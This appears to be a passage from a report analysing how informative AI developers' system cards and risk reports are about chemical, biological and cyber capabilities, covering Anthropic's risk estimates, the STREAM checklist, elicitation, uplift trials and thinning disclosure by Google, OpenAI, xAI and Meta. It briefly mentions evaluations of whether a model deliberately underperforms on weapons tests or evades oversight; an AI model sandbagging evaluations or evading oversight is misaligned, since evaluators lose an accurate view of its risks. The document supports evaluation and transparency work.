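Mowshowitz wrote that he had been wrong to be skeptical of risk reports, because this one contained so much new and sometimes embarrassing information. It still left him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he assumed that Anthropic had presented its best arguments and he had expected them to be stronger. He could not have made that judgment from a list of test scores.

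### Tracing a biological result to the final judgement

Anthropic rates the risk from chemical and biological weapons as low but not negligible. For new kinds of weapons, it estimates the chances of three successive events: a well-resourced group tries to develop a weapon far worse than Covid-19 (1% to 10% for each group), the attempt succeeds (1% to 10%), and someone uses or accidentally releases the weapon (5% to 20% per decade). Multiplying the highest figures gives 1 in 500 for each group, and multiplying the lowest gives 1 in 200,000. The overall estimates that Mowshowitz quotes range from 1 in 50 per decade down to 1 in 20,000. Both overall estimates are ten times the per-group figures, which would fit about ten such groups.

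Mowshowitz thinks most of these inputs are too low, and that Anthropic should take even its highest estimate seriously, since a 2% chance per decade of such a disaster is very large. He also asks how the chance of success can be a fixed range when it should depend on how much help the AI gives. Because the published estimates don't explain this, readers can't tell what a system card's results mean for the risk. For example, if the next model does twice as well at designing viral components, they can't tell whether the 1% to 10% range should rise to 2% to 20% or stay the same.

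Readers can't trace a score to the final rating, but they can follow the written reasoning from the Fable 5 card to the August report and argue with it. The report repeats much of the card's evidence that Mythos 5 could not replace most world-class experts, and adds that an attacker is unlikely to gain much from a single conversation because the model has poor strategic judgement. Mowshowitz replies that a single good answer could be enough for an attacker who is stuck on one technical detail.

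Anthropic had also reworded its threshold for new weapons. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people who might develop such weapons, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The models might therefore have crossed the old one. Google DeepMind also revised its biological threshold before Gemini 3 Pro, but gave readers no way to make the same comparison.

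For known weapons, Anthropic now relies on its filters instead of arguing that its leading models are too weak to help, so Stein-Perlman's first premise is out of date here. Readers need evidence that the filters work, but according to the August report, the filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

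Anthropic later used another model to search these conversations. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have had both harmful and legitimate uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but that similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely. It also changed its February rating from "very low" to "low", because it had not considered these platforms at the time.

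No test of the model's biological skill could have revealed this, which is a strong argument for companion documents. There is also reason for caution about their verdicts, because Anthropic had published a verdict of "very low" while the gap was open.

Finding the reasoning behind a risk rating can take a lot of reading. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes a risk rating to increased uncertainty and refers readers to the August report for the discussion. The two documents total about 400 pages.

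### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI started working towards something similar in September 2026. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) defines safety cases as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results).

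But OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behavior emerges as models become more capable. It instead published early guidelines on technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. These cover keeping a model under control during training, and they don't connect a biology score to a conclusion about weapons.

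OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the safeguards at each stage, from sandboxes during research to protection against misuse after release. *Path to Astra* comes closer to an argument about one model, since OpenAI states which threshold Astra meets, what that means and which safeguards it requires. It concludes that the model is dangerous, which is easier to support than the conclusion that a catastrophe is unlikely. Anthropic tries to support the harder conclusion with its eight claims.

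## Which added details inform a reader about the risk

An argument that a model is safe needs evidence, which in a system card is mostly test results. Some of these results hardly affect how a reader should judge the model. A detail is informative if reporting a different value would change a careful reader's estimate of the chance that the model crosses a capability threshold.

### Why one good test can outweigh ten easy ones

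In an example with invented numbers, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model crosses a threshold for biological weapons. The developer reports that the model passed a test of virology knowledge, but the test is saturated, meaning that nearly every current model passes it. Models that cross the threshold pass 95% of the time, and other models pass 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would cross the threshold and 190 of those would pass, along with 720 of the 800 others. Of the 910 models that pass, 190 cross the threshold, or about 21%, so the test result barely changes the reader's estimate.

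Now suppose the model passed a harder test, one that 80% of dangerous models and 20% of other models pass. Then 160 dangerous models and 160 others would pass, so the reader's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous should rise from 20% to 50%.

Failing the saturated test would have lowered the estimate to 11%, but only 9% of models fail it. A reader therefore needs to know both how much a different result would have changed the estimate and how likely that result was.

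Adding more saturated tests doesn't help much. If the model passed ten of them and the results were independent, the estimate would reach only 30%. It would take about 26 such tests to match the single harder one. Similar tests aren't independent, though, because a model that knows enough virology to pass nine of them will almost certainly pass the tenth. In the extreme case, ten tests provide no more information than one, and the estimate stays at 21%.

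Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company's verdict on automated research depended mainly on the survey of 16 staff members that METR criticized. Most of the test scores could have been somewhat different without changing the verdict. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, has called for harder tests that resist saturation and can show that a model is dangerous, not only that it isn't.

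A detail about method can be as informative as a score, because readers need it to judge how much to trust the score. If the model had failed the harder test, the estimate would have dropped from 20% to 6%. But suppose the system card also says that the tested version often refuses to answer, so that even a dangerous model would fail 75% of the time. The estimate should then drop only to 19%.

Real readers don't know these percentages, and developers don't publish them. Readers mostly need a dangerous-capability section to help them guess the percentages.

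### The STREAM checklist

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a checklist of what developers should report about their chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria in six groups, developed in consultation with 23 experts, including some at AI companies.

| Group | Examples of what a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat | The kind of attacker and the ability that the test concerns; which scores would indicate danger or safety; a sample question |
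| Construction and grading | The number of questions; the answer format; who wrote the answer key; how often graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact version tested; which safeguards were on; the prompts, tools and number of attempts |
| Results | Average or best scores; margins of error; scores under other conditions |
| Comparison | How many experts took the test, their qualifications, time limit and scores, or why there were none |
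| Interpretation | The verdict and the evidence for it; what would have changed it; disagreements among staff; how long they had to consider the results |

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only to tests graded by people, for example, and others only to tests graded by a model. A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and zero otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies the whole list.

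STREAM's standard is very demanding, and it weights all the criteria equally. A report gets as much credit for explaining how the graders were recruited as for explaining what would have changed the verdict, although the second is usually far more informative. Like the Audit Cards scores, STREAM scores assess only the reporting, not the test itself.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the checklist that October to reports on three models from the spring: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers independently judged most of the tests, but only one made the initial judgements for Gemini. All three then discussed the judgements, voted on the few they still disagreed about, and invited the companies to object. They left out uplift trials and red teaming,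 which STREAM doesn't yet cover.

| Report | Criteria at least partly met by its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| o3 | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 (48%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 (26%) |

Other tests did worse. OpenAI met only 8 of 22 criteria for a set of long-form questions about biological risk.

The Claude 4 card, at 122 pages, was several times as long as either of the other reports, but it ranked second for how completely it reported its biology benchmarks. Three reports are too few to show how length relates to quality, and many of Anthropic's extra pages were about subjects that STREAM does not cover.

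Of the 23 criteria that the researchers compared, 16 were at least partly met by one or more of the three reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. Each company could therefore have improved its report by copying the others. No report even partly met the remaining seven. Reed and colleagues single out three of these: a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what would have changed the verdict.

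Nobody seems to have published a STREAM assessment of a 2026 card. Reed and colleagues had the impression in 2025 that reporting was becoming more detailed, and some later cards contain information that the STREAM criteria cover. In the GPT-6.2 card, for example, OpenAI separates the biology tests it used for its rating from those it included only for information. Anthropic has put much of its reasoning in its risk reports, which would not count under STREAM because an assessment counts only what is in a single document. This rule makes sense for someone who will read only the card, but it would make Anthropic's reporting look less detailed than it is.

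### Two sets of scores that were easy to misread

In the o3 card, OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well models troubleshoot laboratory experiments. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better at this than o1.

OpenAI had used a form of the test in which the model picks one correct answer to each question. SecureBio, which developed the test, recommends a harder form in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that form, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Human experts average about 22%.

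Scores on the easier form had probably reached their ceiling, which can be well below 100%. McCaslin and colleagues cite research suggesting that scores on several public biology tests have levelled off partly because the tests contain errors. If 59% was close to the ceiling, even a much better model would have scored about the same, so readers could learn little from o3's score.

OpenAI disclosed which form it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out. But OpenAI could have warned that a tie on the easier form might not mean equal ability. It gave a clear explanation of this kind in the same card for ProtocolQA, a test it had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions.

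The Gemini 2.5 Pro report lacked a different detail, human experts' scores. Google DeepMind compared the model with earlier Gemini models on six tests and found it somewhat better. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from published research, which made the same results look much more worrying. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

Even this comparison makes Gemini look stronger than it was, because Gemini took an easier form of the virology test than the experts did. The researchers disclose this in a caption. Without that detail, their correction would also have misled readers.

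### Elicitation

Elicitation details matter most when a score is low, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt. Developers should therefore give the most detail about the tests they rely on to show that a model can't do something.

Differences in how people run tests seem to be common. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered nearly 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models. When more than one organization reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. This evidence is broader than Stein-Perlman's striking examples, but it covers AI tests in general, and fewer than 2% of model-test pairs had results from more than one organization.

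Reuel and colleagues also found that 96.5% of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where developers and outsiders reported the same results, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and developers supplied none.

The most useful details to disclose are the version of the model, how often it refused, how many attempts it had and which tools it could use. Scores with and without safeguards are better still. On two chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher, so the version without them does not always set the upper limit. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training a model not to refuse may sometimes make it less capable.

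The number of hours staff spent on elicitation is less informative. STREAM's model answer mentions 240 person-hours spent developing ways around a model's safeguards, but a reader can't tell whether those hours produced anything. Shah's objection to rewarding visible effort applies here.

### Human baselines

A system card also needs to describe how its expert baseline was measured. If the experts were tired, rushed or badly paid, they may have scored below their real ability, which would make the model look more dangerous by comparison. STREAM therefore calls for details of how long the experts had, what they could look up and how the developer motivated them.

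Baselines also go out of date. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 and found the model exceeded every expert score on its tests of biological knowledge. Once models are that far ahead, a few more points are little evidence of whether they could replace an expert in practice. The model also did well on SecureBio's more realistic tests, which required it to carry out tasks, but those results were less conclusive.

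A developer can instead compare its model with other models, as Anthropic now often does. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a "ratcheting" effect, in which each model looks acceptable beside the last one while absolute ability becomes dangerous. They suggest asking a panel of biosecurity experts which scores would worry them. The experts' answers would still be opinions, but they would give readers a threshold that doesn't rise with each release.

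### Margins of error

The number of questions in a test is one of the most useful details for its length, because a reader can use it with the score to roughly estimate the margin of error. If a model scores 60% on a test where 65% would be worrying, the margin with 50 questions is about 14 percentage points either way, so the model's true score could easily be above 65%. With 500 questions, the margin is about four points, and the true score is probably below 65%.

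The Claude 4 card includes a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge. On a test that short, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

To tell whether a model is better than the experts, a reader needs both the experts' scores and a margin of error. On the virology test, Google DeepMind published a margin but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic published expert scores but no margin.

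These margins account only for chance in which questions are on the test and how the model answers them, not for poor elicitation or a test that measures the wrong thing. A plain sentence from the developer can be more useful than a statistic for judging those problems. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic called its verdict on novel weapons "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. A careful reader would have been considerably less worried if it had written "a clear judgment."

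STREAM also asks developers to report notable disagreements among the people who interpreted the results. These disagreements can be very informative because those people have seen evidence that the reader hasn't. If a company worries that publishing objections will make staff speak less freely, it can leave out names and report, for example, that two of eight reviewers wanted a higher rating.

### Sample questions

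Anthropic described its 33 questions as testing knowledge of biological weapons and specific steps in weaponization. Reed and colleagues couldn't tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure, or whether a general answer would be enough. A high score would be much more worrying if the questions required detailed planning.

If a system card included one sample question alongside a biology test score, a biologist could judge whether someone who could answer such questions would be any closer to making a weapon.

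Publishing the question might help an attacker, so STREAM's model answer blacks out the pathogen and the laboratory steps. The remaining text still shows that the question requires a detailed protocol and roughly how long a good answer is. Redaction is practical, since OpenAI published redacted questions in its biology research in 2024. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, also recommends one redacted example for each benchmark.

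A published question may also end up in the training data of future models, but losing one question does little damage to a test. A greater danger is that the developer picks an unusual question. STREAM's criteria therefore include whether the example is typical of the test in difficulty and relevance.

### Uplift trials

Uplift trials are potentially the most informative evidence about the lower biological thresholds, because those thresholds concern how much a model helps people, and benchmarks measure only what the model can do by itself.

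Anthropic ran a controlled trial to measure how much the Claude 4 models helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of the nonprofit's index that grades AI companies on safety, lists the trial among the chemical and biological tests on pages 88 to 103 of the system card. McCaslin and colleagues cite it as an example of a valuable test that would be less valuable if outsiders couldn't scrutinize how Anthropic ran it.

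The most important detail is the number of participants. In a hypothetical trial, people who use the model score 50% on average and people who use only the internet score 30%. Within each group, scores typically differ from the average by about 25 points. If each group has ten people, the 20-point difference means the true benefit could plausibly be anything from zero to more than 40 points. If each group has 100 people, the same difference means the true benefit is probably between 13 and 27 points.

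Readers also need to know who took part in a trial. Developers can't recruit terrorists, so they have to guess which volunteers are most like them, and results from biology graduates may be weak evidence about people without scientific training. In its guidance, the Frontier Model Forum asks developers to describe the participants' knowledge of biology and their experience with AI.

How much a trial tells a reader about the risk also depends on the task. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift trials, and many thought that planning an attack on paper was a highly dubious stand-in for carrying one out. Claude 4's trial tested planning. A large benefit in planning may shrink in a laboratory, where people also have to make the steps work, so it should raise a reader's estimate of the risk less than an equal benefit in practical work would.

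Practical trials have limits. Participants have to make something harmless, which may be easier or harder than making a weapon. A trial that lasts a few days can't show what people could learn from a model over several months. A developer can study a whole project or examine one step closely, but doing both at once is difficult. None of these choices is clearly wrong, so the developer has to explain which it made and why.

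This needn't take many pages. In its card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted two biological uplift trials onto pages 27 to 29.

### What would have changed the verdict

If a company would find a reason to declare its model "below the threshold" whatever the tests showed, its verdict gives readers no information about the risk. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that the model was dangerous should still think so after reading the verdict. The company can avoid this by stating before the tests which results would lead to a different verdict.

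STREAM's example answer describes a fictional company that gives a higher risk rating to any model that meets at least three of five conditions. The conditions include that the model beats the average expert on at least two benchmarks, and that novices improve by at least 30 percentage points with its help. The company shares the list with government testers before testing begins. A reader can then see how many conditions the model met, and the next card can use the same list.

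None of the three reports from 2025 had anything this concrete. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but didn't explain how they combined. The warning levels it set for Claude 3 in 2024 were better in some ways.

The strongest objection is that risk judgements involve too much uncertainty for a formula, and a company that commits to one may have to follow it even after learning that a test was flawed. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole, so they ask only for an indicative list, which a company can depart from if it explains why. That seems a reasonable compromise, since the explanation would also inform readers.

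The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. This may be possible for automated research, where Anthropic has already estimated which CoBench score would be worrying. An indicative list would suit the threshold for new biological weapons better, because no single test measures the relevant ability.

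### Repeated benchmarks

Anthropic runs many of the same tests on each new model, and regular readers of its system cards have learned to skim the results. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Mowshowitz focused on what had changed in the Fable 5.1 card because he had reviewed so many similar cards.

Repeating a test across successive models is useful when scores still have room to rise. If three models in a row score 20%, 35% and 50%, a reader can roughly guess the fourth model's score. Saturated scores of 96%, 97% and 96% don't provide a basis for that guess. STREAM asks developers to publish forecasts of future performance, including when a model might reach the next threshold.

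Repeating tests also makes it possible to compare models. The Claude Opus 5 card begins its discussion of dangerous capabilities by stating that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, a claim Anthropic could not support without running the same tests on both. The Fable 5.1 card reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all of Anthropic's cyber tests, so those tests could still distinguish the two models.

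Scores from different cards are comparable only if the tests and the model versions stay the same. In the o3 card, OpenAI warned that its figures for models already in use, such as o1, came from their latest versions and might differ slightly from those published at launch. A reader who copied o1's scores from the older card could mistake a change in o1 for a difference between o1 and o3.

Even a fair comparison depends on the choice of tests. Anthropic acknowledges in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model did better on a particular set of tests. The same is true of claims about what models can do, although Anthropic was writing about how they behave.

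A developer can report most repeated tests in one table, with each model's score and the number of attempts. A test needs further discussion only when its score moves unexpectedly or its method changes. Dropping the old tests would save little space and would hide any surprising result.

### Transcripts

A transcript records what the model did during a test. Like the cases Anthropic selected for the Fable 5 card, a few printed transcripts can't show how often something happens.

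Transcripts are more useful for finding out what a score means. Heron, the invented model, broke into 22 of 40 practice networks. Suppose its developer read the 18 failed attempts and found that the testing software had crashed in nine of them. Heron might have been able to break into as many as 31 networks, the same number as the professionals. If it had instead run out of approaches to try in all 18, the original score would be much more reliable.

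The developer could report this in two sentences by giving the number of failures it read and the reasons for them. One or two excerpts would help specialists check its interpretation. Printing all 18 would add many pages but little information for most readers.

### What developers can withhold

Some details would help attackers more than readers. McCaslin and colleagues cite instructions for acquiring weapons or completing critical steps, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. A developer also shouldn't publish working methods for getting past its safeguards. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic also includes commercially sensitive information among the details to withhold, such as how much computing power it uses and how it trains its models.

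The most informative details, such as the number of questions, the number of participants, the margin of error and the conditions that would change the verdict, would rarely help anyone build a weapon. One exception is scores for each step of a weapons project. These could show an attacker where the model is most helpful, so a developer might publish only the overall score.

Elicitation is harder to report, because the details that would prove a test was thorough may include ways to defeat the model's safeguards. STREAM lets developers leave such details out if they share them with an independent group and print that group's statement in the card. A reader learns much more from a specific statement, such as "we reviewed the prompts and could not raise the score", than from "we reviewed the testing".

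### Other uses for the extra pages

Some details that do little to help readers estimate the risk are useful to others. Researchers who want to repeat a test need the settings, the grading instructions and the exact model version. Testers at other companies can borrow methods and learn from mistakes.

Organizations that grade AI companies also use the detail. For one of Anthropic's cards, the Future of Life Institute recorded the elicitation setup, the baselines and the scores that would indicate danger or safety, with page numbers for each. But it also remarked on the high level of detail and the 30 pages of alignment tests in its notes on the Claude 4 card. If graders give credit for length, developers have a reason to write more whether or not it informs anyone.

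McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page reporting template, and they found that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria when they wrote their own examples. A developer with ten biology tests would need more space than that, but not hundreds of pages. Dhar and colleagues want researchers to measure both how much work a report takes and how well readers understand it, which would help determine how much detail is worth writing.

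Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 people who evaluate models, build with them or work on policy, and found that these groups needed different things from the same results. Their website therefore has one view for researchers and another for policy readers. A developer could similarly divide a system card, with the verdict, the decisive tests and the main doubts in a short section, and test settings and repeated scores in an appendix.

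## Whether some developers' reporting became thinner

Critics have accused Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI of reporting less about their models than they promised or than they used to. These complaints conflate four different problems. A card may be shorter than the previous one, contain fewer results, or come out weeks after the model or never. The developer may also have moved results to a companion document, where someone who reads only the card won't see them.

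Reporting becomes thinner only when readers lose tests, results or reasons. Checking for this requires comparing a model's card and companion documents with those for the same developer's earlier model of similar standing. The Fable 5.1 card, for example, was shorter than its predecessor mainly because Anthropic cut pages that weren't about dangerous capabilities. Lateness is a separate fault, since a card published a month after the model's release can be as detailed as any other, but people have used the model without it in the meantime.

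### Seven developers in July 2025

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute counted the pages seven developers had published about their leading models, and how many of those pages dealt with "frontier risks". The second count is close to a count of pages on dangerous capabilities, although for Google it also includes tests of whether a model could get around oversight.

| Developer | Model | Total pages | Frontier-risk pages |
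|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 122 | 36 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 31.5 | 16 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 8 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 22 | 0 |
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | GLM-4 | 12.5 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | no card found | 0 |

Anthropic's card was seven times as long as Google's but had only four and a half times as many pages on frontier risks. OpenAI and Google each devoted about half of their much shorter cards to these risks. OpenAI reported the most from outside testers, with five pages, compared with two for Anthropic and half a page for Google.

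The count misses some companion documents. Anthropic had published a 25-page report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, and Google DeepMind had published a 45-page paper on its tests of stealth and situational awareness. Adding them would widen the gap between these two companies and the bottom four.

The table shows which developers were reporting little in mid-2025, but not whether any of them reported more before or after that.

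### Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet. Two weeks later, Google still had not published a card for it. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) contrasts this with Google's earlier promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish a report on every major release that was more powerful than the existing state of the art. Each report would include dangerous-capability tests, as far as Google could responsibly disclose them. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct that October and at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

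A Google DeepMind spokesperson told the reporters that the company had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming". If this is accurate, only the report was late.

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out on April 16, about three weeks after the model's launch. An AI governance expert quoted in Fortune called the six-page card "meager". In the card, Google promised a detailed technical report once per model family, after the 2.5 models became generally available. It also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon".

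Google then filled in much of what was missing. It published the technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), in June, and by July the card had 17 pages, eight of them on frontier risks. The reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore late, but it was thin only for its first few weeks.

Google's names for the model may partly explain the delay. In a May revision of the card, Google called the March version "Experimental" and its successor "Preview". Both names suggest an unfinished product, and Google had tied publication of its technical report to general availability. But the "Experimental" label did not make the model safer for the people already using it.

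### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4

Google's later reporting alternated between long documents and very short ones.

| Model | Date | What Google published on dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | A separate 25-page report |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | One paragraph relying on Gemini 3 Pro's results |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | About three pages, with few scores |
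| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Three short paragraphs relying mostly on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | A table of verdicts without scores, and a separate report |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | One paragraph relying on Gemini 3.7 Flash's results |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | A separate report of more than 90 pages |

Although people argued about what it left out, the Gemini 3 Pro report was a clear improvement on the earlier eight-page document. It included fewer kinds of cyber test, and Google DeepMind explained in a footnote that it had retired the older ones because they added little to the results from its main set of challenges. Readers lose much less when a developer drops a test for that reason than when it drops a result that affects the verdict.

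A month later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) covered the subject in one paragraph. As Anthropic did with Opus 4.8, the company cleared the model by comparing it with a more capable one, Gemini 3 Pro. The five-page card isn't an example of thinner reporting, because if Flash really was weaker in the relevant skills, readers would have learned very little from a repeat of 25 pages of tests.

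Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is an example of thinner reporting. The company described Gemini 3.1 Pro as its most advanced model for complex tasks and ran a full evaluation of it, but summarized the results in a table at the end of a nine-page card. For more detail, the card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report. Readers can learn from that report how the tests work, but it doesn't contain the new model's results because it was published three months earlier.

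The loss of detail is easiest to see in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind had reported Gemini 3 Pro's scores on both its older and newer hacking challenges. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it reported "an increase in cyber capabilities" but gave no score for either set. The earlier verdict had depended on Gemini 3 Pro completing none of the 13 newer challenges, and readers can't tell from the new card whether Gemini 3.1 Pro solved any of them.

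Google DeepMind also reported less about biology. In November, it charted scores on outside benchmarks, described its experts' attempts to get dangerous information from the model and summarized what outside testers found, but in February it wrote only two sentences. According to the two documents, Gemini 3 Pro gave information that was "accurate and occasionally actionable", while Gemini 3.1 Pro could give information that was "highly accurate and actionable", though still too incomplete at critical stages to reach the threshold. The newer model was apparently more helpful to an attacker, yet Google DeepMind published less of the evidence that it was still below the threshold.

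The card's reporting on AI research is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, on a scale adjusted to human performance, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one challenge, the model cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human reference solution took 94. Mowshowitz complained that Google had reported these gains without details, which was a little unfair. But the card doesn't give the alert threshold, so readers can't tell how far below it the model scored.

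He called the summary "way better than nothing" but still "rather unacceptable" for a model that could claim to be at the frontier. His judgment seems right. Google's own rule requires a new risk assessment when a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. Google had the results of a full evaluation, though this doesn't prove that it saw a large jump, because it also tests on a fixed schedule.

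The promise of regular dangerous-capability reports was also poorly kept in this period. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed a full safety report for only one model, Gemini 3 Pro.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) made the problem slightly worse by referring readers to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card for more information, which in turn refers them to the Gemini 3 Pro report. The reasoning was also weaker than for Gemini 3 Flash, because the company no longer argued that the new model was less capable, only that it was not materially better in the relevant areas. The company acknowledged that the model "excels at agents and coding", which are useful skills for hacking, and it ran extra cyber tests for this series. It reported that the model was below the cyber threshold but left out the scores.

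The August card for Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google DeepMind, 2026) is also short, but this one links to a separate safety report for Gemini 3.7, so its length doesn't show that Google was disclosing less. The card has a table that gives verdicts in words. In expert red teaming, some of the experts got accurate, usable information at every stage of both scenarios they tried, so the model reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind kept it below the capability threshold because the average red-teaming score, which the card doesn't give, was modest and the experts had to steer the model to get some of the details.

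The table also has more verdicts than before, because Google added another set of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, to its framework in April 2026. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, by Flynn, King and Dragan, describes the framework. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) came out three weeks after the Gemini 3.7 Flash card and has one paragraph that relies on the 3.7 results.

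Gemini 4 Argon is the best model to compare with Gemini 3 Pro, since each was the first of a new generation. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on September 30 as "rolling out soon", and Google made it generally available on October 13. Google DeepMind's list of model cards also dates its card October 13, so users did not have to wait three weeks for the card, as they had with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

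Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives 12 pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, seven to cyberattacks, 15 to manipulation and eight to safeguards against misuse. The report has a section on outside testing for each kind of misuse, and one on whether the model noticed the weapons tests or deliberately did badly on them. Another five pages cover how far AI is speeding up AI research. The company found no significant acceleration overall, but found that AI was automating some parts of the research.

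Google's reporting therefore grew with each new generation but became thinner in between. It was thinnest for Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026, and the Gemini 3.5 Flash card had the same gap because it relied on the same results.

### OpenAI's gaps in early 2025

OpenAI released Deep Research in early 2025 and published the system card weeks later. Nolan and Kahn mention the delay in the same article as Google's missing card. Although late, the card had substantial results, including the hacking score that Stein-Perlman later wanted OpenAI to explain.

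OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. According to Fortune, OpenAI said this was because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". That reason is consistent with the White House pledge, which covered only models more powerful than the state of the art. Google later made a similar argument for Gemini 3 Flash, but it published the argument in a card and named the stronger model it was relying on, which OpenAI could also have done in a page or two.

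By 2026 OpenAI was also publishing cards for less prominent models. It released the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) on May 4 as a separate document from the GPT-5.5 card. OpenAI also runs a regularly updated web page of safety results on matters such as harmful content, jailbreaks and false statements, but the page doesn't replace any of the dangerous-capability results.

OpenAI's dangerous-capability sections have become much longer since GPT-4, though in early 2025 it published one system card late and released one model without a card.

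### xAI started from nothing

The Future of Life Institute found no system card for xAI's Grok 3 and no safety tests in its announcement post. xAI then released Grok 4 in July 2025, again without a card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted that xAI had not made the White House commitments but had signed the Seoul commitments, which include being open about risk assessments and their outcomes.

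Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no testing. He said it had run dangerous-capability evaluations on Grok 4, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly and whether the results called for more safeguards. Hendrycks may well have been right that xAI tested the model, but his statement answered none of these questions.

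xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date August 20, more than a month after the release. Since then the company has published more regularly. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed in September, with tests of a nearly final version of the model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, has separate sections on weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

It lists no such section for automated AI research. In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute also complained that xAI had no data on this subject and that its procedures didn't connect crossing a threshold to a decision about release. xAI's reporting had little room to shrink after Grok 3, and it grew by Grok 4.20 but still had a large gap in 2026.

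### Meta and Llama 4

Meta's April 2025 card for Llama 4 has about one page on frontier risks. Meta wrote that it had tested whether the model could automate cyberattacks, find and exploit security flaws, and help with chemical, biological and other weapons, but it published no scores. The card has nothing on AI research.

This would be thin reporting for any leading model, and it matters more for Llama because Meta lets people download it. Once someone has a copy, Meta can't add a filter to it or cut off a user who turns out to be dangerous. The tests before release are therefore the last chance to find a problem, and readers had to trust Meta's account of the results.

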